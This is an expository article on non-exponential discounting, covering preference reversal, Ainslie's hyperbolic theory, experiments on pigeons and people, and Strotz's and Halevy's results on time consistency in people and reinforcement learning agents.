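# Conflict over time within a single reward: non-exponential discounting in people, animals and artificial agents

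## Reward, value and discounting

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use it to describe how an agent weighs a benefit now against a benefit later. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a pigeon or a computer program. A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward that arrives after a delay t. If d(t) is 0.2, then 100 points after that delay count for 20 points today.

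An agent whose only aim is to get more reward can still make a plan and later drop it without having learned anything new. This conflict comes from the shape of the agent's discount function and does not require two competing aims, such as the wish to drink and the wish to stay sober. If the weight of a reward does not grow by a constant proportion per unit of time as the reward draws near, the agent can rank the same two options differently at different times, which researchers call preference reversal. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie built a theory of impulse and self-control on this fact. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, mostly uses exponential discounting, in which that proportion is constant, but it is unclear how much this protects its agents from preference reversal.

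### One reward currency

Ainslie and reinforcement learning both assume that everything the agent cares about can be measured and compared on a single scale of reward, though they arrive at this assumption in different ways.

On his website, Picoeconomics, Ainslie allows that the brain may have separate centres for different kinds of reward. But a person has only one set of limbs and limited attention to direct them, so centres that favour different actions must compete for that attention. Whatever process settles the competition is, in effect, a single reward centre. In *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie (2005) supports this by citing the neurophysiologists Shizgal and Conover, who hold that orderly choice requires the brain to represent all competing resources "on a single, common dimension". Reward in this sense is the power to select behaviour, and it need not be pleasant. An urge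 to panic or brood counts as rewarding if it wins the person's attention.

Ainslie argues against the very old idea that a person contains two faculties, such as reason and appetite, ego and id, or "cool" and "hot" thinking, and is inconsistent because sometimes one takes over from the other. He thinks this explanation is too easy and doesn't fit many cases, because people also change their minds in this way when no strong appetite is at work.

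The argument from limbs and attention proves a bit less than it seems to. Someone with one pair of hands has to choose between actions that need them, but those choices need not fit a single scale of value. A person could choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, and no scale could rank the three drinks in a way that matches all three choices. Theorists of reinforcement learning have worked out how consistent choices must be for such a scale to exist.

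Their starting point is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field. It holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

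- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, with the same probability, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: for any three prospects in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

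An agent that meets these four conditions has a utility number for every history. That number is not yet a reward in the usual sense, because the worth of the latest step might depend on everything that came before it. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition. Adding the same step to the front of two histories must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor that depends only on that step. The utility of a history equals the reward of its first step plus a discounted utility of the rest if and only if all five conditions hold.

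Many people think these conditions are too strong. Completeness is an obvious one to question, because someone who cannot compare justice with mercy violates it, unlike a shopper who has compared an apple with a banana and is indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this point to argue against the hypothesis, since a single number cannot represent goals that resist comparison or lack a common measure. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that no standard single-number reward, which depends only on the latest step, can express three classes of task: those with several separate objectives, those that call for risk aversion, and "modal" tasks, whose goals concern what could happen as well as what does. Defenders reply that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes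 that single-number rewards are the best general route to intelligence.

The puzzle can be studied without settling these questions. Internal conflict would be unsurprising in an agent that had two goals and no common measure for comparing them. Assuming a single measure of reward rules out that explanation, so any remaining conflict probably comes from how the agent treats time.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning agent

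A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps. At each step it is in some state, which is its situation as far as that matters for what comes next. It takes an action, and the environment responds with a reward, which is a number, and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from time t as the sum of the rewards from then on, each multiplied by a power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

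G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows that policy. Everything after the first term of the sum contains at least one γ. Take that γ out, and what remains is the return from the next step, so that G_t = r_t + γ G_{t+1}. Averaging over what might happen gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

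V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the expected value. The equation relates the value of each state to the value of the next state.

Suppose a corridor has four rooms, with 8 points in the last room and nothing in the others, and let γ be 0.5. The last room has value 8, the third has value 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, the second 2, and the first 1. Each earlier room's value can be calculated from its own reward and the discounted value of the next room, without adding up all future rewards. A learning program can therefore update its estimates after each step. If it estimates the third room's value at 3 and then steps into a room it values at 8, it can immediately raise the 3 towards 4.

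Murphy explains that the discount factor γ keeps the return finite when a task has no end, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and that it also favours reaching rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start, while one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. If the length of a task is fixed and known, γ can be 1.

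A reward of 1 at every step for ever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent looks. This effective horizon is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Murphy likens discounting by γ to assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second expects to last about two seconds. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight keeps shrinking. With γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away has 36% of its full weight, and one 100 steps away has 0.6%, which is negligible for most purposes.

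### Three discount curves

The return weights a reward t steps away by the exponential discount function, d(t) = γ^t. The defining feature of this function is that each further step of delay multiplies the reward's value by the same factor, γ, however long the delay already is.

The exponential form came into economics with Paul Samuelson's 1937 article "A Note on Measurement of Utility". As the title suggests, Samuelson was after something else. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that he wanted to measure how much utility a person gets from income, where existing methods could only rank one basket of goods above another. He imagined a person spreading a sum of money over a period, and proposed to work back from the pattern of spending to the utility behind it. For that he needed a rule for weighing later utility against earlier. He let the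 person maximise

J = ∫ U(x) e^(−πt) dt

where x is the flow of income spent at time t, U(x) is its utility, and π is a constant rate of discount. Over one unit of time the factor e^(−π) does the work of γ.

Samuelson assumed a constant rate "for simplicity" and "in the first instance", though Fievet remarks that he does not seem to revisit the assumption later. He also wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that a person maximises an integral of this form. That objection applies to the whole idea that a person adds up separate moments of satisfaction, as well as to the exponential curve. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, cite another passage in which Samuelson stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary. They conclude that economists use exponential discounting because it is tractable, and that rationality does not require it. They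 do describe one situation that forces an agent to discount money exponentially. Someone who can freely borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate i will do so with γ = 1/(1 + i), because the market will always exchange a sum today for a later sum at that rate.

The hyperbolic discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how impatient the agent is. A reward loses half its weight at a delay of 1/k. The curve falls steeply at short delays and slowly at long ones. According to *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019), many experiments on people, monkeys, rats and pigeons favour this shape over the exponential. Hyperbolic discounting has no effective horizon of the kind just described. With k = 1 per day, one point a day for 1,000 days is worth about 7.5 points at the start, and the total grows without limit as more days are added.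 An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 would never value such a stream at more than 2 points.

Some economists prefer a compromise, the quasi-hyperbolic function. It gives an immediate reward a weight of 1, and a reward delayed by t steps, where t is at least 1, a weight of βδ^t, with β and δ both between 0 and 1. The factor β reduces the weight of every delayed reward by the same proportion, and δ discounts each step of delay as γ does. On Picoeconomics, Ainslie describes the curve as an exponential one with a spike on top. He writes that theorists proposed it to fit cases in which the chooser's appetite or emotion is aroused, and he does not think it can explain temporary preferences in general.

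The table gives the weights at four delays, in days, using β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 as example values for the quasi-hyperbolic case.

| Discount function | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 4 | Delay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.328 | 0.295 |

The most important comparison is how much weight a reward loses with one extra day of delay. For the exponential agent, the weight halves whether the delay goes from 0 to 1 day or from 4 to 5. For the hyperbolic agent, the first step also halves the weight, but the second reduces it by only a sixth. For the quasi-hyperbolic agent, the first step reduces the weight by 55% and the second by 10%.

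This is also why the exponential form suits the Bellman equation. Suppose tomorrow's state has a value of 4. That could mean 4 points on arrival or 8 points a day later, since the hyperbolic agent (k = 1) and the exponential agent (γ = 0.5) would each value both rewards at 4 once tomorrow comes. Today, the exponential agent values both at 2, but the hyperbolic agent values the 4 points at 2 and the 8 points, which are two days away, at 2.67. So a hyperbolic agent cannot multiply tomorrow's value by a constant to get today's. It needs to know how far away the rewards are, and a single number for each state does not contain that information. The hyperbolic curve violates the fifth condition of Bowling and colleagues for the same reason, since the effect of an extra step on the difference between two histories depends on when their rewards come.

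### The running example

One choice is enough to compare the curves. Today is day 0, and an agent can have either 60 points on day 4 (the smaller-sooner option) or 100 points on day 5 (the larger-later option). Both options are certain, and the agent learns nothing along the way that is relevant to the choice. Points are the reward itself, so 100 points are worth 100 when they arrive. The agent cannot save, lend or borrow points, so interest rates do not affect the choice.

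Two agents face this choice. One discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day, the other exponentially with γ = 0.5 per day. Both halve the value of a reward over the first day of delay, so neither starts out more impatient than the other. Both are very impatient by ordinary standards, which keeps the arithmetic short. The exponential agent has an effective horizon of two days, and its discount factor corresponds to an interest rate of 100% a day.

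Each agent uses a sliding discount function, which measures delay from the moment of choice. On day 0, the agent therefore compares 60 × d(4) with 100 × d(5). If it is still free to choose on day 4, it compares 60 × d(0) with 100 × d(1). On either day, it prefers the 100 points if their weight is more than 0.6 times the weight of the 60.

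## Preference reversal and the evidence for it

On day 0, the hyperbolic agent gives the 60 points a weight of 1/5 and the 100 points a weight of 1/6. It values them at 12 and 16.7, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. By day 4, the 60 points are available at once and count in full, while the 100 points are still a day away and count for half. The agent now values them at 60 and 50 and takes the 60, which is a preference reversal.

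The exponential agent prefers the 60 points on both days. As the rewards draw near, their discounted values rise by the same factor, so the 60 points are always worth 1.2 times as much to the agent as the 100 points. A more patient exponential agent, with γ = 0.9, would prefer the 100 points on both days.

| Day of choice | Hyperbolic agent: 60 points | Hyperbolic agent: 100 points | Exponential agent: 60 points | Exponential agent: 100 points |
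|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 16.7 | 3.75 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 30 | 33.3 | 30 | 25 |
| 3.5 | 40 | 40 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The hyperbolic agent's two curves cross on day 3.5, half a day before the smaller reward. While both rewards are far off, one more day of waiting hardly affects their weights, so the agent prefers the larger reward. When the smaller reward is imminent, the extra day halves the larger reward's value, and the agent switches to the smaller one.

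A hyperbolic agent does not reverse on every pair of rewards. Let x be the wait for the smaller reward at which the agent is indifferent between 60 points and 100 points a day later. Then 60/(1 + kx) = 100/(1 + k(x + 1)), which gives x = 1.5 − 1/k. This is half a day for k = 1 but negative for k = 0.5, so an agent with k = 0.5 always prefers the 100 points. If the smaller reward were 90 points, the agent with k = 1 would be indifferent eight days ahead, so it would already prefer the 90 on day 0. To observe a reversal, an experimenter has to find amounts and delays that suit the subject's k.

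### From pecking rates to a curve

The hyperbola came out of research on pigeons. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck at two keys, each of which gave grain for the first peck after an unpredictable interval. As Ainslie (2015) recounts, the birds divided their pecks in proportion to how often each key paid. When experimenters varied the size of the deliveries, the pecks matched the sizes. In 1967 Chung and Herrnstein put a delay between the successful peck and the grain, and the birds then pecked in inverse proportion to the delay. For two keys that pay equally often, this matching law says that

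B₁/B₂ = (A₁/A₂) × (D₂/D₁)

where B is the number of pecks at a key, A the amount of grain it gives, and D the delay. Halving the delay on one key doubles its share relative to the other.

Herrnstein's birds spread many pecks over a continuing flow of rewards. Ainslie applied the law to a single choice, where one peck determines which reward the bird gets. If rewards attract pecks in proportion to A/D, then A/D might also measure what a delayed reward is worth, and the bird should pick the reward with the higher ratio. A rule for dividing many pecks need not govern a single peck, so this was a conjecture, but experimenters could test it.

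The bare ratio cannot be quite right, because it makes any immediate reward infinitely valuable. The form that most psychologists use, which James Mazur proposed in 1987, adds 1 to the denominator, giving V = A/(1 + kD), the amount multiplied by the hyperbolic discount function. But even the bare ratio produces preference reversal. In the running example, it values the two rewards at 15 and 20 on day 0, and values them equally a day and a half before the smaller reward.

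In *Specious reward* (1975), Ainslie credited the economist Robert Strotz with the underlying idea. In the 1950s, Strotz had noted that people often change their preferences as time passes even though they have learned nothing new, and he drew a discount curve that fell steeply at first and then flattened. He gave no formula for the curve, but the matching law supplied one.

Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, lists four predictions of hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbola should fit choices better than an exponential curve. Preference should shift from the larger-later to the smaller-sooner reward as both approach. Subjects should sometimes act in advance to put the smaller reward out of reach, and they should choose more patiently when they decide on a series of choices at once. The second prediction, preference reversal, is the most direct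 to test because it requires no curve fitting.

### Pigeons

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested six hungry pigeons. A peck at a green key brought 2 seconds of access to grain after D seconds, and a peck at a white key brought 4 seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so choosing the earlier reward did not let a bird fit in more meals. The experimenters varied D between 0.01 and 12 seconds and changed it only when all the birds' choices had settled. They ran 320 daily sessions of 40 to 45 trials over 11 months.

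With the delay D at 0.01 seconds, all six birds preferred the smaller reward. As D increased, all six switched to the larger one, each before D reached 8 seconds. When the experimenters returned D to 0.01 seconds, four birds went back to the smaller reward, but two kept choosing the larger one every time, perhaps because they had formed a habit.

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green had reported reversals in pigeons in 1972, in an experiment that also let the birds commit themselves in advance. Cultural norms and hints from an experimenter cannot easily explain such results. Doubt about whether the grain will come cannot easily explain them either, since Ainslie and Herrnstein's birds had thousands of trials in which to learn that it did. But each peck in their experiment was final, so a bird that chose the larger reward 12 seconds ahead could not switch as the smaller one came near. The experiment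 establishes that preference depends on delay. It did not test whether the same bird would abandon its choice as the delay ran out, though it is natural to infer that it would.

### People questioned on a single day

In 1994 Leonard Green and colleagues offered people pairs of hypothetical sums: $20 or $50, $100 or $250, $500 or $1,250. When people had chosen the smaller sum because it came sooner, adding the same delay to both sums reversed their preference. The team then looked for the delays at which preference switched. If either the exponential or the hyperbolic formula were exactly right, plotting the larger sum's delay at the switch against the smaller sum's delay would give a straight line. For most subjects it gave a curve, so neither formula is exactly right.

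Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, found that 34 of 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both delays got shorter. Keren and Roelofsma (1995) offered people a choice between a smaller sum and a larger one four weeks later. 82% preferred the smaller sum when they could have it immediately, but only 37% did when it was 26 weeks away.

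People's impatience seems to keep falling as delays grow, even when neither reward is immediate. *Temporal discounting when the choice is between two delayed rewards* (Green, Myerson and Macaux) found that the degree of discounting fell steadily as the delay to the sooner reward grew. Ainslie reports that people who would take $50 after one year over $100 after three often lost that preference when both delays grew by three years. The quasi-hyperbolic function cannot produce this switch, because it applies the factor β equally to both delayed sums and otherwise discounts them exponentially.

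Preference reversal also depends on the reward. According to Ainslie, people did not reverse their preferences when experimenters paid them small sums of money during a session, but they did when the reward was relief from a loud noise, or when the money was delayed by weeks, months or years.

All these experiments with money use a cross-sectional design, which compares a person's answers to different questions at about the same time. A longitudinal design offers the same person the same pair of rewards again when the dates are closer. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, explain why a cross-sectional design cannot replace a longitudinal one. Suppose a boy wants to buy his girlfriend a present for her birthday in three weeks. He prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks, because the larger sum would come too late. He also prefers $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in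 26 weeks. Together, these answers look like a preference reversal. But if he is asked again in 26 weeks, he will still want to wait for the $110, because the birthday will have passed. His choices depend on the calendar date, and he never changes his mind about either pair.

### The same people questioned again

Ainslie and Haendel ran an early longitudinal test in 1983 with 23 patients in a substance-abuse programme. The patients chose between a sum of money on Friday and 25% more the following Monday, and they could choose again when Friday came. Over repeated rounds, they switched to the smaller sum 26 times and to the larger one 4 times. However, anyone who took part more than once would have learned that the first choice was not binding, and so had little reason to take it seriously.

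Sayman and Öncüler (2009) used nearly the same design with 38 business students and got the opposite result, with 66 switches to the larger sum and 29 to the smaller. Read and colleagues suspect that group pressure explains both findings. In each study the participants knew one another and could talk. Recovering addicts might have urged each other to take money for the weekend, while business students might have urged each other to take the better return.

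Read and colleagues questioned people individually by email. In their first experiment, 128 people chose on four successive Tuesdays between a smaller sum and one that was £1 larger but came a week later, such as £20 within a day or £21 in a week. Each week one person in fifteen received one of their choices for real. On the first Tuesday, 47% chose the smaller sum when it was immediate, compared with 38 or 39% for pairs further ahead, which is the usual cross-sectional pattern. As the later pairs came due one by one, the shares choosing the smaller sum were 41%, 37% and 39%, almost unchanged. People who looked hyperbolic on the first Tuesday did not, on the whole, become more impatient as the payments drew near.

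In the second experiment, the researchers made the immediate reward arrive sooner. They asked 201 Americans to choose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later, without warning, they let people choose again, this time between $20 within the hour and $21 in two weeks. The researchers slept in shifts so they could answer emails at any time of day.

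| Longitudinal test | Reward | Switches to smaller-sooner | Switches to larger-later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel | Money | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | Money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | Mostly gift certificates | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | Gift certificates | 19 | 20 |

From their two experiments combined, Read and colleagues estimated a 95% probability that between 43% and 58% of switches go towards the smaller reward. Many people who switched that way gave a reason that had come up since their first choice. One woman, for example, had realised that her husband's birthday was near. Such a switch is not a preference reversal in the strict sense, because the person has learned something.

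Defenders of hyperbolic discounting have replied that people remembered their first answers and wanted to be consistent. But many people did change their answers, about equally in both directions. Ainslie also argues that when rewards invite mental arithmetic, people show preferences they have learned to express rather than their spontaneous ones. Read and colleagues see no reason to treat impatience as more basic than patience.

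A simpler limitation is that the date of payment may not be the date of the reward, because a gift certificate can be spent later and money is interchangeable with other money. The running example assumes that the two dates are the same. In experiments with people, food comes closer to meeting that assumption than money does.

In 1998, Read and van Leeuwen asked 200 people to choose between fruit and junk food a week ahead, and again just before they ate. Seventy switched from fruit to junk food, and five switched from junk food to fruit. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* counts this as consistent with hyperbolic discounting if healthy food carries a larger, later reward, but nobody measured whether it does. Read and colleagues imagine someone who keeps booking a Thai restaurant and then goes to a Greek one. Nobody would conclude from this that Greek food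 is the smaller, sooner reward. The best-controlled tests on people therefore use a reward that fits the theory rather badly, while the food study uses a suitable reward but does not control what makes one option smaller and sooner than the other.

### Whether a fitted curve predicts the switch

If hyperbolic discounting causes reversals, a person's k should predict when they will happen, but it does so only roughly. In a 2019 study by Pope and colleagues, smokers had higher values of k and needed a longer delay before both rewards to switch to the larger one. Kable and Glimcher (2010) examined individual choices in which the fitted curve predicted that adding 60 days before both rewards would change the preference. Most people did not change, and those who did were as likely to switch in the opposite direction as in the predicted one.

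These tests used one k for both rewards, though people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022), in *In search of the preference reversal zone*, therefore estimated two rates for each person, one for £820 and one for £1,000, from choices between hypothetical sums at delays of up to two years. A computer then worked out a pair of questions for each person on which their preference should reverse. The first offered £820 after a delay or £1,000 after a longer one. The second shortened both delays by the same amount, so that the £820 was available immediately.

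Very few of the 107 people in the analysis reversed. Most chose the £820 both times, so they were more impatient than their curves implied. When the computer picked shorter delays, people preferred the £1,000 throughout, as predicted. Glautier and colleagues think the reversals may occur at delays between these two sets. The delays averaged 4.3 months in the first stage and 54.4 months in the second, so the predictions required a long extrapolation. Small errors in k also shift the predicted crossing. In the running example, an experimenter who estimated k at 0.8 when it was really 1 would expect the crossing six hours before the smaller reward instead of twelve.

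The comparison between the two curves was no clearer. The hyperbola predicted the second-stage choices better for 75 of the 107 people. But when the researchers later fitted the formulas to all the choices, a single-rate exponential curve did best overall, even though it best described only 36 people and a single-rate hyperbola best described 42. The whole procedure took about 15 minutes, so even if it had succeeded in predicting where a person's answers differ on one day, it would not have shown whether that person later changes a plan.

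### Rival explanations

Some other explanations predict a hyperbolic-looking curve but no reversal. In one, the discount rate depends on the length of the interval being judged. Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, proposed that people discount more over a period when they judge it in parts than when they judge it whole. For example, someone might discount more over twelve months judged one after another than over the same year judged at once. Most experimenters compare an immediate sum with sums at various delays, so longer delays are also longer intervals, and impatience per day seems to fall as the delay grows.

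An agent's discounting might depend only on the interval between the two dates it is comparing, with a weight of 1/(1 + interval in days). On day 0, such an agent values the two options in the running example at 12 and 16.7 immediate points, as the hyperbolic agent does. But when it chooses directly between the options, it discounts the 100 points to 50 over the one-day gap between them and takes the 60. On day 4 the gap is still one day, so it makes the same choice.

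Read found strong evidence of this subadditive discounting in three experiments and no evidence that impatience declines with delay. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, found subadditive discounting again when people named the amount that would make two options equal, along with weak evidence of declining impatience. Subadditive discounting cannot be the whole explanation, because preferences still changed with the delay when Keren and Roelofsma kept the interval between the rewards at four weeks and when Ainslie and Herrnstein kept it at 4 seconds.

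Doubt about the reward can have a similar effect. A person who doesn't fully trust post-dated cheques may take $100 in cash over a cheque for $110, but prefer the larger of two cheques. If the first cheque turns out to be good when its date comes, the second probably is too, so the person has no reason to change the plan. Uncertainty about timing alone does not change an exponential agent's plans either. The agent averages γ^t over the possible delays. As long as neither reward could have arrived yet and no news comes in, both averages grow by the same factor each day, so their order stays the same. If a long wait suggests that the reward is never coming, the agent may give up, but it does so in response to new information. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) combines a constant risk of losing the reward with the surprise that a person anticipates.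 The risk alone produces exponential discounting, which is consistent over time, so the model's nearly hyperbolic discounting depends on the anticipated surprise.

A more recent challenge is that the hyperbola may come from people's difficulty in working out what a delayed sum is worth. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, found that people whose choices looked more hyperbolic also chose less consistently and were less sure of their answers. The pattern grew stronger when the problems were more complicated, and it appeared almost unchanged in tasks that needed similar calculations but involved no delay. This last result is evidence against the view that the curve measures only how people feel about waiting. Enke and Graeber (2021), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, add that such uncertainty can explain why discounting often looks hyperbolic even when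 neither reward is immediate.

Random mistakes of this kind would make people change their plans in both directions about equally often, as in the email experiments, but systematic ones could cause preference reversals. Suppose an agent with a true γ of 0.5 is unsure of its arithmetic and moves every delayed weight halfway towards 0.3. Its weights for delays of one, four and five days become 0.4, 0.18 and 0.17. On day 0, it values 60 points on day 4 at 10.9 and 100 points on day 5 at 16.6, so it prefers the 100. On day 4, it compares 60 with 40 and takes the 60 points. Hyperbolic discounting predicts the same reversal, but this agent would choose the 60 points both times if it calculated the weights exactly.

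Appetite can also produce real changes of plan. The economist George Loewenstein argues that many impulsive choices come from cues that arouse a desire, like the smell of frying bacon. Because the bacon is usually close by when we smell it, we attribute the choice to closeness in time. This would explain the snack experiment without any particular discount curve. Ainslie accepts that arousal plays a part but doubts that it explains reversals in general. People procrastinate over dull tasks, and some bad decisions, such as buying a house against one's better judgement, take longer than any state of arousal could last. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) models an agent whose discounting varies at random. This model can also reproduce choice reversals, which become stronger if the agent overestimates how patient it will be.

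People tend to discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, and this magnitude effect can make even exponential curves cross. Suppose an agent discounts the 60 points with γ = 0.5 and the 100 points with γ = 0.55. It values them at 3.75 and 5.03 on day 0, and at 60 and 55 on day 4, so its preference reverses. Green and colleagues found a large effect in 1994, with a fitted k for $50 nearly three times that for $1,250. The effect is less dependable for sums as close as £820 and £1,000. Glautier and colleagues had to exclude 84 of 193 people with usable data because these people's exponential rate was not higher for the smaller sum. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether animals show the effect at all, so it is a doubtful explanation of the pigeons' reversals. Reversing in this way also requires a separate rate for each size of reward, so an agent that applies one γ to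 every reward cannot do it.

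## Time consistency and why only one sliding curve has it

An agent is time consistent if the plan it judges best now is still the plan it judges best later, provided it learns nothing unexpected. The hyperbolic agent in the running example is not, because its preference reverses between day 0 and day 4. The exponential agent is time consistent, and exponential discount functions are the only sliding ones that guarantee time consistency.

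### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Many researchers have inferred from answers given on a single day that people will break their plans. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, showed what this inference takes for granted by separating three properties of choices between dated rewards:

- Stationarity: on any given day, delaying both options by the same amount does not change the choice.
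- Time invariance: moving the day of choice and both reward dates by the same amount does not change the choice. Only the delays from the moment of choice matter, not the calendar date.
- Time consistency: moving the day of choice while the rewards keep their dates does not change the choice.

Three versions of the running example are enough to tell these properties apart.

| Agent | On day 0: 60 on day 4 or 100 on day 5 | On day 0: 60 at once or 100 on day 1 | On day 4: 60 at once or 100 on day 5 | Properties |
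|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 60 | All three |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1, delay measured from the day of choice | 100 | 60 | 60 | Time invariance only |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1, delay always measured from day 0 | 100 | 60 | 100 | Time consistency only |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 on day 0 and 0.5 on day 4 | 100 | 100 | 60 | Stationarity only |

Stationarity requires the two choices on day 0 to match. Time invariance requires the two choices that offer 60 points immediately to match, and time consistency requires the two choices about days 4 and 5 to match. If two of these pairs match, the third must match too. Halevy uses the same reasoning to prove that any two of the properties imply the third for all amounts and dates. Drouhin (2017) points out in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* that an agent that has one property but lacks another must therefore lack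 the third. This is why the last three agents in the table have only one property each.

The agent that always measures delay from day 0 gives day 4 a weight of 1/5 and day 5 a weight of 1/6, and never revises these weights. On day 4 it still values the 60 points at 12 and the 100 points at 16.7, so it waits. The boy who wanted money for a birthday present was also time consistent, although his choices were not stationary.

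A one-day experiment tests only stationarity. Tjalling Koopmans, the economist who introduced the property, stressed with his colleagues in a 1964 paper that it concerns only the preferences that guide present decisions (quoted in Millner and Heal, 2018, *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*). To infer from a violation of stationarity that a subject will abandon a plan, a researcher has to assume time invariance.

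Halevy tested that assumption on first-year students at the University of British Columbia. In the main experiment, 117 students chose between $100 and various sums from $99 to $110 a week later, both with the $100 paid that day and with it paid in four weeks. After four weeks, they chose again between an immediate $100 and a later sum.

| Properties of the student's choices | Students |
|---|---|
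| All three | 41 |
| Time consistency only | 15 |
| Stationarity only | 25 |
| Time invariance only | 12 |
| None | 24 |

A one-day experiment would have misjudged 40 of these students, because 25 had stationary preferences but changed their choices, and 15 had non-stationary preferences but kept to their choices. Only three of the 117 had the hyperbolic agent's pattern, with time-invariant choices that were more impatient when the sooner payment was immediate. In a second experiment, five of 59 students had this pattern.

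A difference of one dollar counts as a change of preference in these figures. When Halevy allowed for differences that small, the share of time-consistent students in the main experiment rose from 48% to 60%. Some of the remaining students may have been unexpectedly short of cash on one of the two dates, which would count as new information.

In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Halevy's argument relies on the unstated assumption that a reward's worth does not depend on what comes before and after it. Schwarz imagines someone who likes an occasional glass of wine, had none yesterday and will have one in nine days. This person wants wine today but not in ten days, so the preferences are not stationary. On day 10 the person still doesn't want wine and has not changed any plan. The preferences also violate time invariance as Halevy defines it,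 although the taste for occasional wine is the same on both days. The objection does not affect the running example, because points add up and 60 points are worth the same whatever the agent received the day before.

### Strotz's theorem

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who is free to reconsider a plan will still carry it out. He distinguished two reasons for giving a future date a particular weight. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because of how far away the date is, or because it is a birthday. As the date approaches, the weight due to distance changes but the weight due to the birthday does not. Strotz proved that if a discount function depends only on distance, the person is sure to keep to the plan only if the function is exponential, which he called the "harmony case".

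Suppose an agent can have a smaller reward A after t days or a larger reward B one day later. It chooses B if B × d(t + 1) is greater than A × d(t), that is, if d(t + 1)/d(t) is greater than A/B. As the days pass, t gets smaller while A/B stays the same.

If the ratio differs between two delays, there are amounts for which A/B lies between the two values, and the agent chooses B at one delay and A at the other. The agent avoids this for every pair of rewards only if the ratio is the same at every delay, a constant written γ. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, so d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ², and in general d(t) = γ^t. An exponential agent is also consistent about rewards several days apart, because the ratio for a gap of n days is γ^n at every delay.

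In the running example, A/B is 60/100, so the agent waits when the ratio is above 0.6.

| Ratio d(t + 1)/d(t) | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.833 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

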